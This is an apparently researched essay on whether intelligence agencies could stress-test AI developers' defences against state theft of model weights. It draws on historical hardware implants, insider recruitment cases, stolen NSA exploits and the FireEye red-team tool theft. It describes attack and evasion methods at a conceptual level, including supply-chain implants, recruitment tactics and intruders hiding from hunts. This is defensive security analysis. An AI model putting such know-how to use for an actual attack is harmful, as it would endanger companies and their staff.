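| Custom hardware | Made for one model of machine, with circuits new to NSA's engineers | Mostly devices that anyone can buy or assemble |
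| Stray emissions | Specialist receivers and laboratories, with secret methods | Rarely part of the test |
| Cover identity | A genuine career, or a company set up for the purpose | A uniform, a story and a copied badge |
| Law | Breaks the target country's laws and hacks bystanders | Stops at the contract and at whatever the client can authorise |

A company could narrow some of these gaps by paying commercial testers to stay for six months, or to design a circuit board that looks like a normal part of its servers. Legal limits are harder to overcome, because paying the testers doesn't secure the consent of the company's landlord, its neighbours or a supplier in another country.

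The published cases provide the least evidence about stray emissions. The typewriter bug was a transmitter that someone had to install, so it isn't an example, and none of the other operations is known to have relied on stray emissions.

### An AI data centre and its suppliers

Model weights are much harder to steal by hidden radio than the typed text the Soviet listeners collected, because the files are far larger. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fill one terabyte and the radio can send one megabit a second. Copying the weights would take about 93 days of continuous transmission, while sending a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a thousandth of a second. A hardware implant is therefore more likely to steal keys or passwords, or to open a path into an isolated network, than to transmit the weights itself.

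A state could add a hardware implant to a developer's servers at many points. The processors, memory, network cards and power supplies come from different companies, often in different countries. Another company assembles the servers, and a carrier delivers them. Technicians replace failed parts throughout the servers' lives. A state that controls any of these steps has the kind of access that Soviet customs had.

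The Defense Science Board described in 2013 what a modern GUNMAN might look like. An attacker removes the silicon from a chip's packaging and puts in an altered version, which behaves normally in every test until something triggers it, such as a particular input or a software update. The attacker could put such chips in one machine or in a whole batch at the factory. The board noted that complex chips had more than 2 billion transistors and that fully testing one would take years. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors have 208 billion transistors.

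Searching for such a chip would also be a far larger job than NSA's. A full rack of recent AI servers weighs about a ton and a half, so NSA's 11 tons would be seven or eight racks, while a large AI data centre can have more than a thousand. Spot checks would probably not be enough. In another invented example, if 16 of a data centre's 10,000 servers have been altered and inspectors take apart 100 at random, they have only about a 15 per cent chance of opening any of the 16.

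The comparison with the Moscow embassy fits a data centre abroad better than one in Virginia. Deliveries to a Virginia data centre don't pass through a rival's customs service, and its owner can choose suppliers and inspect their factories. Maneki describes how the embassy depended on its hosts for electricity and heat, and how the Soviets switched off the lift while NSA was moving its equipment. A host government would have similar power over a foreign company's data centre.

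### What could an agency do with the company's consent?

An agency could lend a developer its entry teams with fairly little risk of exposing its secret methods. Engineers who find an implant in a rack can take it apart, but they can only observe a break-in. Guards might remember a visitor, and cameras might show a lock opening in four seconds without showing why, but the team can take its tools away afterwards. The exception is a method that works on a lock or badge system used worldwide, because the agency could lose the use of it everywhere if footage revealed how it worked.

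Cover identities are also manageable, as long as the agency creates new ones. Staff will eventually learn that the cooling engineer was a tester, and some will look up the engineer's company. If the agency had used the same company abroad, its real operations would be at risk. A new identity costs money but exposes nobody else. It won't be as convincing as van Sabben's, because the agency can't create a real career and marriage for a quarterly exercise. Persuading an employee to help raises separate problems.

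An agency listening for stray emissions from outside the building would be unlikely to be detected during the test, because a receiver transmits nothing and leaves nothing behind. But it would reveal what its receivers can do if it reported to the company that it had recovered a password from 80 metres away. It could instead just advise the company to shield a particular room, though the company might hesitate to spend millions on an unexplained recommendation.

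Intercepting a delivery would be among the most useful tests, and the agency could do much of it without a secret implant. With the supplier's and carrier's agreement, a team could divert one server, open it, add a harmless circuit board and send it on, then see whether anyone at the data centre noticed. A careful owner can make such tampering easier to detect, as NSA did in 1984. It x-rayed every replacement machine before shipping so that it could compare the images later. It also coated components with a material that would show tampering, marked the staples on the crates microscopically, and put light sensors in the trailers to record when anyone opened the doors.

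The company would know its checks were poor if it missed a plain circuit board. But even if it found the board, it would have to test its checks with a real implant as good as the typewriter bug to know whether it could find one.

But a real implant would be the agency's biggest risk. NSA identified five generations of the bug from the 16 typewriters and traced the change from batteries to mains power. It also worked out that Soviet designers knew how American inspectors searched, because the bug filtered out the signals that one American detector was designed to pick up. An AI developer's hardware engineers could learn similar things from an American implant, such as which inspection methods it can evade and, by implication, which ones it can't.

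The agency could keep control of the implant by fitting it to a single server, recording the serial number and removing it before anyone repaired or returned the machine. The agency would still have to decide what to do if the company's inspectors found the implant first. The company could agree in advance to hand over any suspicious part unopened, but its engineers would then not learn how to find the next one. They might also x-ray the part, as NSA's technician did with the typewriter, before they realised it belonged to the test.

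The agency could hardly reproduce tampering at a chip factory. It would have to reveal its capabilities to the chipmaker to get consent, or secretly tamper with the chips without consent. Altered chips could also reach other customers if they got into the wrong batch. A more practical choice is a leg-up, in which the company being tested gives the testers the control of one server that an altered chip would have provided, and sees how far they get. This tests everything after the implant activates, but not whether the company could have found the chip beforehand.

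## Could a test include recruiting or coercing employees?

A test could include a volunteer who plays a spy, or a tester who applies for a job under a false name. But bribing or threatening employees who don't know about the test would do real harm. This rules out much of what a top state can do to recruit or coerce people. The limit comes more from law and ethics than from secrecy, so it would remain even if an agency were willing to expose every tool it owned.

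### How a state gets an insider

A state has several ways to obtain an insider:

- Payment, in cash, gifts or the promise of a job.
- Ideology. Ana Montes, a US defence analyst arrested in 2001, spied for Cuba because she opposed American policy, not for money.
- Pressure on relatives. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, write that the Chinese Communist Party uses people with family or financial ties to mainland China as sources, including US citizens. They are describing a general practice, which is no evidence against any particular employee.
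- Blackmail, in which the service finds or engineers a damaging secret and threatens to reveal it.
- Placement. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a remote software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The new hire's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived.

A recruiter can combine these, and can start with requests that seem harmless.

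### The Saudi recruitment at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East. An appeals court opinion reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) describes how Bader Binasaker, a close aide to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman, cultivated him:

1. In June 2014, Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for some Saudi entrepreneurs and met Binasaker.
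2. Binasaker asked for help getting the prince's account verified. Someone at the prince's foundation later reported an impersonator. Handling such requests was part of Abouammo's job.
3. In London that December, Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption, and Binasaker followed up with a dossier on it.
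4. Shortly afterwards, Abouammo began using an internal tool to look up the account's email address and phone number.
5. In February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Two more payments of the same size followed after Abouammo left Twitter in May.

Abouammo told the FBI that one reason he left was "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts. He denied passing on any private information. The trial judge found no direct evidence that he had, but a significant amount of circumstantial evidence.

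Abouammo said he also introduced a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, to Saudi officials. The introduction gave them a replacement when Abouammo left. Alzabarah met Binasaker in May 2015 and then repeatedly opened the same anonymous account. After Twitter questioned him about it, he fled to Saudi Arabia with his family and went to work for the prince's foundation.

A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned only the conviction for falsifying a record, because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, according to Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. He had left prison a year before the ruling.

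### Linwei Ding was probably acting for himself

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the thefts began in 2022, three years after he joined Google, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. He also founded his own company in Shanghai. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

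Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's economic espionage convictions on 20 August. He wrote that there was no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding meant "to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", a description that does not fit a well-run intelligence operation.

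*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, the start-up programme that had invested in it, and three related firms.

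Winning the appeal won't let the government show that China recruited him. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria ruled before the trial that the espionage statute doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Anyone who counts espionage convictions to estimate how often states recruit technology workers will therefore include some people who acted alone.

The difference affects what a company should test. Limits on what one employee can copy would work against both men. Training staff to recognise a foreign intelligence officer might have helped with Abouammo, but would have done little to stop Ding, who doesn't seem to have needed a recruiter.

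### Why a test can't copy this in full

A company can consent to an attack on its own systems, but it can't consent to blackmail on an employee's behalf. Lack of consent alone doesn't rule out a test, since ordinary phishing tests also deceive people who never agreed to them. But blackmail can do far more harm than the day of embarrassment that follows clicking on a fake invoice. An employee who believes for a week that a foreign service will hurt their parents suffers real fear, and learning that it was a test doesn't undo that.

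A test that includes a real offer can turn an employee into an offender. Suppose testers offer an engineer $100,000 for an encryption key and the engineer accepts. The company now has an employee who has agreed to betray it but might never have met a real recruiter. It would probably dismiss the engineer. If prosecutors brought charges, the defence would argue entrapment, meaning that the government had induced a crime the engineer wasn't otherwise disposed to commit.

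Some of the harm would occur before the agency approached anyone. To choose a target as a foreign intelligence service does, the agency would have to look into employees' debts, affairs and relatives abroad, compiling blackmail material on its own country's citizens. If it copied the practice that Harris and Harris describe, it would also single people out by where their families live.

A recruitment test could also expose the agency's people and methods. An employee who reports an approach can hand over the messages and describe the recruiter. In the Twitter case, investigators never recovered the two men's WhatsApp messages, but they still pieced the relationship together from emails, bank transfers and the logs of Twitter's internal tool. An agency could invent a new cover company for a test, but an experienced recruiter would still be recognizable. If a foreign service learned how the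 agency chooses and courts people, it could look for the same pattern among its own officials and might catch real sources.

### What the rules for testing banks forbid

European banks already undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, mostly by commercial testers, without the defending staff knowing. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), which governs many of these tests, prohibits "illegal and unethical actions" by anyone taking part. Earlier TIBER-EU guidance, from 2018, listed blackmail and threatening or bribing employees among the actions prohibited for testers.

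*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the legal requirements for such tests, allows testers to exploit staff through social engineering but expects them to stay within "ethical and legal boundaries". A tester can therefore trick a bank clerk into revealing a password but can't pay the clerk for it.

The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Its commercial testers are subject to the Bribery Act 2010, under which paying someone to betray an employer's trust can be a crime. Private testers couldn't use the act's defence for conduct necessary to the proper work of an intelligence service. A British intelligence agency might be able to, but it would have to show that bribing an employee was necessary when a volunteer could have played the part.

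Time would limit a test even if the rules allowed bribery. The Commission wants the active part of a test to last at least 12 weeks. Binasaker gave Abouammo the watch about six months after they met, so a 12-week test that began when they met would have ended before the gift. The most suspicious act by then would have been a request to verify an account.

### What the substitutes measure

In most substitutes, testers assume that recruitment has succeeded and measure what the insider could then do. Only a few substitutes provide any information about how hard the recruitment would have been.

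| Substitute | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer insider | What could someone in this job take, and would anyone notice? | Whether a real employee would agree to do it |
| Insider credentials | How far could an attacker get with this login? | An employee's knowledge, habits and physical access |
| Insider role in a nuclear-plant drill | Can the guards stop attackers who have inside help? | How the attackers got that help |
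| False job applicant | Would hiring checks catch a planted candidate? | The loyalty of existing staff |
| Fake recruiter's first message | Would employees report an approach? | What they would do after months of friendship |
| Counterintelligence sting | Would this suspect sell secrets? | Everyone who isn't a suspect |

The insider credentials that Nevo wants testers to have are easy to provide and put no employee at risk, but a tester with a borrowed login doesn't know where things are and may set off alarms that an employee wouldn't. An employee who volunteers for the test knows which systems matter and can hide the simulated theft among ordinary work. At Twitter, a volunteer in Abouammo's job could have shown in an afternoon that a partnerships manager was able to look up a dissident's phone number. Testing whether anyone would notice would have taken longer, since Abouammo's own lookups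 went on for about two months.

Volunteers can also test rules that require two people. If copying the weights requires a colleague's approval, the company can ask one volunteer to try alone and then ask two to try together.

Nuclear plants have used the same approach for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock assaults on each plant at least every three years. Its rules assume that attackers may have an insider who actively helps, such as by disabling alarms, or who only supplies information. The planners can tell the mock attackers what an insider would know, so nobody has to corrupt a guard. Plants use separate measures, such as background checks, to make recruitment less likely. Nevo cites the commission's rules as a precedent for stricter screening at AI companies, though such screening might require changes to employment law.

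Placing a candidate in a job at the company is the only state method that a test can reproduce almost completely, because only the tester does anything dishonest. A few executives would know about the test, while the recruiters and interviewers would treat the application as genuine. An agency could supply a better false identity than a commercial firm. However, hiring might take longer than one of Nevo's quarterly exercises, and the company would have to decide beforehand what the new employee may access.

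Counterintelligence services do make recruitment offers to real people. In 2009 an FBI employee posing as an Israeli intelligence officer telephoned Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had held high-level clearances. Nozette agreed to sell secrets and eventually received a 13-year prison sentence. But the FBI already had reasons to suspect him, so his case is very weak evidence of how many other scientists would have agreed.

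An agency could estimate how many employees would accept a recruitment offer only by making offers to people it had no reason to suspect, and even then the estimate would be imprecise. If it approached 100 people and all of them refused, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. In a company of 1,000, that would be 30 people, and an attacker may need only one. It's hard to justify the harm of such an experiment for so little information.

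Sending only a fake recruiter's first message would be much less harmful than a full attempt at recruitment or coercion, and may be more useful because it would show how many employees report such approaches. Testers could pose as a consultancy offering to pay for advice on the AI industry, count how many employees tell the security team, and stop there. To see why reporting matters, suppose a foreign service approaches employees one at a time until someone either accepts or reports it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of accepting. If half of those who refuse report the approach, the service has about a 10 per cent chance of getting an insider before the first report. If only one in ten of those who refuse report it, the chance rises to about 34 per cent.

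These numbers are invented, and they make the company look safer than it is, because a patient recruiter gives people nothing to report at first. Abouammo would have had no reason to tell Twitter's security team that a Saudi client wanted an account verified. A test of first messages would mostly measure how well employees resist clumsy recruiters. To learn how well it could detect careful ones, a company would do better to check whether employees report expensive gifts and whether anyone asks why a partnerships manager keeps opening the same account.

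## Could testing a company that is already penetrated give the tools to foreign spies?

Yes, it could, if the spies control the right machines. Chinese hacking groups had copies of at least two NSA-linked exploits before anyone leaked them, and one group probably rebuilt its copy from a recording of an attack. As far as anyone outside government knows, both copies came from real operations, but a test would give spies the same opportunity to copy tools on a friendly network.

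An intruder who is already inside when the testers arrive could get at their tools in several places:

- On the network. A machine that records traffic can capture an exploit on its way to the target. Encryption may hide the exploit in transit, but not from someone who controls the computer where it arrives.
- On the computers the testers break into. The intruder can copy any file they leave there, or the contents of the memory while a tool is running.
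- In the security team's records. Staff may save a suspicious file, discuss it by email or describe the flaw in a report.

An intruder who reads the security team's email would also get a list of weaknesses the company hasn't fixed yet. Any test carries that risk, even one that uses only public tools.

### Are AI developers already penetrated?

Harris and Harris write that all of America's frontier AI labs "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab staff and former intelligence operatives. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

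Most of these sources are anonymous, and the report's opening chapters describe no confirmed break-in at an AI laboratory by a foreign state. The public cases it cites are less direct. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, which shows only an attempt. Linwei Ding stole secrets from Google, but was probably acting for himself. Chinese state hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' cloud data. The Microsoft case is the most worrying of the three, because Microsoft has far more security staff than most AI developers.

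Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, says Chinese intelligence services are "very likely targeting" American laboratories. This is easier to believe than the stronger claim that China probably has access to model weights already. Arnold relies on Harris and Harris for that claim, so the essay isn't a second source for it.

Even if Harris and Harris are right, the intruder might not be able to capture anything from a test. A researcher recruited by China could hand over research, but would probably never see an exploit. A hacker with administrator access or an insider on the security team might see one. Nobody has published enough to estimate how likely either case is. Still, RAND's third security level requires a company to assume that some attackers are inside, and an agency would be unwise not to do the same.

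### Two exploits that ended up in Chinese hands

On 31 March 2016, hackers attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, a backdoor that the Shadow Brokers did not release until April 2017. An hour later they used the same tools on an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, attributes the attacks to a group known as APT3, which other researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that the company had never seen this before.

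Symantec considers whether the group rebuilt the tools from traces of an NSA attack in captured network traffic, took them from a poorly secured NSA server, or received them from a rogue insider. It finds the first explanation best supported. The group never used the framework that NSA's operators used to manage such tools, which suggests that it had only a few of the tools. But its copy of DoublePulsar worked on newer versions of Windows than the copy that later leaked, so it may have obtained a more recent one than the Shadow Brokers had. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, said only that nobody knew how the group got the tool.

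Lechtik and Grossman (*UPSynergy*, 2019) found further evidence in the group's attack program that it had worked from a recording. Windows computers exchange messages when they share files, and each connection has its own identifying numbers. In the group's program these numbers were fixed, as if someone had copied them from a particular connection. The program also contained fragments of messages that it never used, and what looked like the name of a computer and its user. The group had also found its own zero-day to make the attack work on more versions of Windows, which would have been unnecessary if it had NSA's complete set of exploits.

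If the group did use a recording, Lechtik and Grossman think it came from a machine the group controlled. They think this was more likely a Chinese computer that NSA had attacked than a foreign computer that the group had already broken into. The second possibility should worry an AI developer.

The other exploit gives an attacker who is already on a Windows computer full control of it. Itkin and Cohen (2021), in *The Story of Jian*, found that the Chinese group APT31 used a copy of EpMe, an exploit from the NSA-linked Equation Group. EpMe existed by 2013. The core of the copy, which they call Jian, dates from 27 October 2014. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin caught Jian and told Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017.

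The two programs share details that serve no purpose, including a pair of characters that makes no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Both contain code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe has that code because it shares a module with another Equation Group exploit that did work on Windows 2000. In a debugging message, Jian's developers wrongly call the flaw an overflow, so they may not have fully understood what they had copied.

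Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual files. They suggest three ways it could have got them: during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, during an NSA operation on a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring, or by attacking NSA's own infrastructure. They don't choose between the three, and nothing they published shows which is correct.

Jian, APT31's copy of NSA's EpMe exploit, is a reason to treat a rival copying an exploit as worse than a defender finding it. A defender's discovery usually leads to a patch, and the agency knows what it has lost, whereas an exploit that a rival quietly copies keeps working for both sides. More than two years passed between the date on Jian's core and the patch, and Itkin and Cohen think APT31 probably used it against American targets. Counting lost capability-years misses that harm, because NSA could have kept using EpMe throughout.

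Rebuilding an exploit from a recording used to take expert work, as it did for APT3. AI models that can find unknown flaws can presumably also help identify the flaw a recorded attack exploits, so more intruders may now be able to rebuild exploits this way.

### Spying through another service's operation

Intelligence agencies use the term "fourth-party collection" for gathering intelligence by exploiting another service's hacking operation. A leaked NSA slide deck, *Fourth Party Opportunities* (2015), lists four forms: passive acquisition, active acquisition, stealing or sharing victims, and repurposing. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) explains how they work. A passive collector intercepts stolen data on its way to the hackers. An active collector breaks into the servers the hackers use to control their malware, and can then take over their access to a victim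 or reuse their tools.

NSA staff read internal United Nations data as Chinese spies collected it, according to Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015).

Outsiders seldom see such operations. Passive collection leaves them nothing to find, but Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe two probable traces of active collection. In one, investigators found a backdoor on a server belonging to the hacking group NetTraveler, which had no reason to install one because it already controlled the machine. In the other, somebody had briefly added an invisible image to the control panel of another group, Crouching Yeti. The image loaded from an address in China and probably recorded details of whoever logged in. The researchers think the address was most likely a false trail.

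A red team's servers would also be an attractive target. A rival who broke into one could collect tools before the testers had used them, along with anything the testers had copied out of the company. This is another reason to let testers steal a dummy file instead of real model weights.

### How NSA checks for other intruders

NSA has faced this problem on foreign computers, and the Shadow Brokers' files contained part of its solution. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) describes an NSA team called Territorial Dispute. According to the article's intelligence sources, NSA set up the team after hackers stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter in 2007. The team was meant to catch foreign hackers sooner, but it also came to help NSA's own operators. One official said the operators had begun to worry that other intruders on the same machine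 "could steal or figure out what we were doing".

The team wrote scripts that searched a computer for signs of other hackers, such as particular file names or changes to settings. By 2013 the scripts covered at least 45 operations, mostly with two to five signs for each. If a script found something, the operator could get an instruction to seek help or pull back. Former officials told The Intercept that operators mostly didn't know what they were looking for. One of the searches was for Stuxnet, which few people at NSA knew about.

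*King of the hill* (Guerrero-Saade, 2020) describes how cautious the operators had to be. A separate list had more than 5,000 entries, mainly files that operators had come across on victims' computers. Most had the instruction "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK", and some of these files turned out to be ordinary CD-burning programs. The list even marked a later component of the Lamberts toolset as unknown, although it identified an older one as friendly.

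If NSA would abandon a successful break-in because of an unfamiliar file, it would probably hesitate to use its best tools on a network where the staff joke about Chinese spies. But a test has one big advantage over an operation in Tehran, because the testers can ask the company what an unfamiliar file is.

### Security software that sends copies to its maker

Security vendors, as well as intruders, might collect a test tool. Many security products upload suspicious files to the vendor so that its analysts can study them and protect other customers.

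In October 2017 the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the Russian government had obtained classified NSA files, including the source code of attack tools. As Security Boulevard's *More Than 120 Malware Detections Triggered on NSA Employee's Computer* (2017) summarises their account, an employee of NSA's hacking division took the files home in 2015, and Kaspersky's antivirus software on the employee's computer copied them.

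Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* agrees that the software copied the files but disputes most of the rest. The company was researching the Equation Group in 2014 and had written signatures to detect the group's tools. Between September and November that year, the signatures matched 37 different files on a computer near Baltimore. The software automatically uploaded the suspicious files and an archive that contained some of them. The archive also held what looked like source code and four Word documents with classification markings. An analyst told the chief executive, who ordered the archive deleted. The company kept the malware and says it found no sign that the files had left its network.

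Kaspersky also found that someone else might have taken the files directly from the computer. On 4 October 2014, the computer's owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor. According to Fortune (2017), Kaspersky found no evidence that anyone except the Israelis had hacked its own systems. The NSA declined to comment on the findings.

Kaspersky had an interest in clearing its name, and outsiders can't check either version of what happened to the files afterwards. The two sides also disagree about what the software was looking for. Fortune reports that Kaspersky denied the Journal's claim that its programs searched for keywords including "top secret". But both sides say the software copied the files, which matters more for a test. If Kaspersky's account is right, signatures written to catch malware were enough to trigger the copying. A product on an AI developer's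 network could copy a tester's tools the same way. The maker's analysts wouldn't know about the test and wouldn't have promised to keep it secret, and a foreign service might be reading their files.

### The theft of FireEye's red-team tools

Intruders can also penetrate the testers' own networks. On 8 December 2020, FireEye, an American security company that tested its customers' defences, announced that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools it used for those tests. The tools ranged from simple scripts for exploring a network to complete attack frameworks. FireEye had not seen anyone use the stolen tools, but it immediately published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly signatures to help other companies detect the tools.

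A few days later FireEye revealed that, while investigating its own break-in, it had uncovered a much larger espionage campaign. The hackers had got in through an update to SolarWinds's network management software, and about 18,000 organisations had installed that update. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

FireEye could publish countermeasures without revealing a zero-day because none of its stolen tools contained one. An intelligence agency would face a much harder choice. Publishing signatures for a secret tool would let targets everywhere detect it, but keeping quiet would leave companies in the agency's own country without warning. An agency could avoid this choice by giving its red team only tools for which it would be willing to publish countermeasures after a theft, but this would exclude many of its secret exploits.

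### What the precautions cost in realism

The company could stop its security products from uploading samples during the test, and the agency could take custody of the logs afterwards. But some products depend on the maker's servers to decide whether a file is dangerous, so the company would be testing a weaker defence than it normally has. It would be better to leave detection running and redirect the samples to storage that only the agency can read. The maker would have to agree to this, so a few of its staff would learn about the test. Neither arrangement would stop an intruder who was recording the traffic independently.

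If the agency built its test tools from separate code and ran them from servers it used for nothing else, an intruder would find it much harder to trace foreign operations from a captured tool. Guerrero-Saade describes such separation as good counter-intelligence practice, "though costly and redundant". It needn't make the test much less realistic, although new tools may be less polished than ones that operators have used for years, and easier for the company to catch. But separation can't protect the flaw that a tool exploits. APT3 apparently learned about one such flaw from NSA's traffic and then wrote its own program to exploit it.

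The testers could instead cross the ordinary network with public tools and use their secret exploit only in an isolated segment, which the company would build from clean machines and disconnect from everything else. An intruder on the office network would see only the public tools. But the test would no longer show whether an attacker could get from an employee's laptop to the weights in one continuous operation, or whether the people who monitor the ordinary network would notice the exploit. The segment would also have to be clean from the start, which is hard to guarantee because a state could have tampered with the servers before delivery.

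The obvious first step is to hunt for intruders before the test starts. This also makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the hunters will find forgotten accounts and badly configured machines, and the company will fix them. The testers then attack a more secure network than a real thief would have found before the hunt.

A hunt may also warn the intruder. Someone who controls a computer can see which files a search program looks for, and can hide them or go quiet until the hunters leave. Guerrero-Saade criticizes Territorial Dispute on these grounds, arguing that an enemy who reads a list of signs can learn what the hunter knows and how to avoid detection. The intruder might also infer from a sudden hunt that something worth watching is about to happen.

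NSA would have more to lose from this than a commercial hunter would. The Intercept reports that NSA may have been tracking some of the Dark Hotel group's tools in 2011, about three years before security companies discovered them. That knowledge would make NSA's hunt better than anyone else's, but it is also worth keeping secret. If the agency searches a penetrated network for signs that only it knows, it may lose track of the same intruders everywhere else.

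Canada's signals intelligence agency found a partial solution, which Guerrero-Saade describes from leaked slides. Its implants sent general information about a computer back to the agency, which compared it there with what it knew about other hackers, so the list of signs that identified them never had to be on the computer. An AI developer could similarly send copies of its system records to the agency testing it on a regular schedule, such as every month. An intruder couldn't tell from these transfers that a test was coming, though a careful one could still falsify the records at their source.

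A hunt that finds no intruders would reduce the risk of capture but not eliminate it. In an invented example, there is a 30 per cent chance that a foreign service is inside the network, and a 20 per cent chance that it would capture the exploit if it were. The test then has a 6 per cent risk of capture. If a hunt that would find 70 per cent of intruders finds none, the chance that the service is inside falls to about 11 per cent, and the risk of capture to about 2.3 per cent.

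That optimistically assumes the intruders who escape the hunt are no better than the others at capturing tools. If half of them would capture the exploit, the risk after a clean hunt is still about 5.7 per cent, so the hunt has made hardly any difference. An agency with a method it must not lose should therefore not rely on a clean hunt alone.

If the hunt finds a foreign service, the agency should postpone any test that uses secret tools. The company will already know that a state can get into its network, and investigators can find out how close the service got to the weights. They may want to watch the intruder before removing it. Meanwhile, the company would have to act as though it had found nothing, and might even have to let a harmless test with public tools go ahead.

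## What does a failed attack show when the strongest methods were left out?

A failed attack shows only that these testers did not get in with the methods their rules permitted and the time they had. The company may have no weakness, or it may have one that the testers overlooked, ran out of time to reach or were ordered not to use. By contrast, if a team copies a dummy file from the server that holds the model weights, the company has a weakness, whatever methods the team left out.

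Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains this asymmetry. A secure system is one that nobody will ever break into. A break-in therefore shows that a system is insecure, but no number of years without one shows that it is secure, because one could still happen. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't show the password was safe, but it also doesn't refute a prediction that a thief will guess it one day, because the prediction has no deadline.

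One successful attack can refute the claim that a set of defences is sufficient. To refute the claim that a defence is necessary, a critic would have to produce a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley mainly complains about claims of necessity, which accumulate because no evidence can refute them.

A company that survives a restricted test can't conclude that it is secure. But no observation could refute the claim that a company isn't safe until NSA has attacked it with every method it has. Supporters of full-strength tests would do better to make a testable prediction, such as that these tests would succeed against at least three of the next ten companies that had survived a restricted one.

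The people writing the SL5 standard describe its aim in two ways. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology writes of security "capable of withstanding" the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, write only that it "could plausibly thwart" those states' top-priority operations. No test can confirm either claim, but a single theft by a top state would refute the first. The second better reflects what anyone can know but is harder to refute, because after a theft its supporters could still say that the defences had stood a plausible chance.

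*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests a practical way to deal with this. Drawing on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, it proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples. Someone makes a claim, others look for an attack that breaks it, and the claim changes when they find one. On this view, a failed attack is about as informative as the search behind it. At a well-defended company, a restricted test leaves out the places where a counterexample is most likely to be.

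The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, warned in 2018 and again a year later that tests without a realistic attacker may leave commanders and network owners with "a false sense of confidence". It also observed in 2018 that an Army red team needed more time to reach its objectives in a growing number of cases. It attributed this partly to better defences and partly to the team having too little time to prepare the attacks that the enemy it was imitating would have used. Someone who saw only the results would probably have attributed the extra time entirely to better defences.

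### Closing one route out of four

The example below uses invented numbers to show how much a restricted test can miss. The routes are of the kinds that Nevo lists, and each would take a foreign state all the way from outside the company to the weights.

| Route | Chance of success before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws and deceptive emails | 30% | 5% |
| A secret flaw in network equipment | 30% | 30% |
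| An altered server | 30% | 30% |
| A recruited employee | 40% | 40% |
| At least one route works | about 79% | about 72% |

The attacker fails only if all four routes fail. If the routes are independent, the chance of that before the test is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.21, so the attacker has about a 79 per cent chance of getting the weights.

The test covers only the first route. The testers fail, the company fixes the small problems they found, and everyone agrees to lower the attacker's estimated chance of success by that route to 5 per cent. The chance that all four routes fail is now 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.28, so the attacker still has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding by at least one of them.

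The tested route is now a sixth as likely to work as before, but the attacker's overall chance of success has fallen by less than a tenth. Closing that route completely would only bring the overall chance down to 71 per cent. To get it below 10 per cent, the company would need to hold each of the four routes to about 2.6 per cent.

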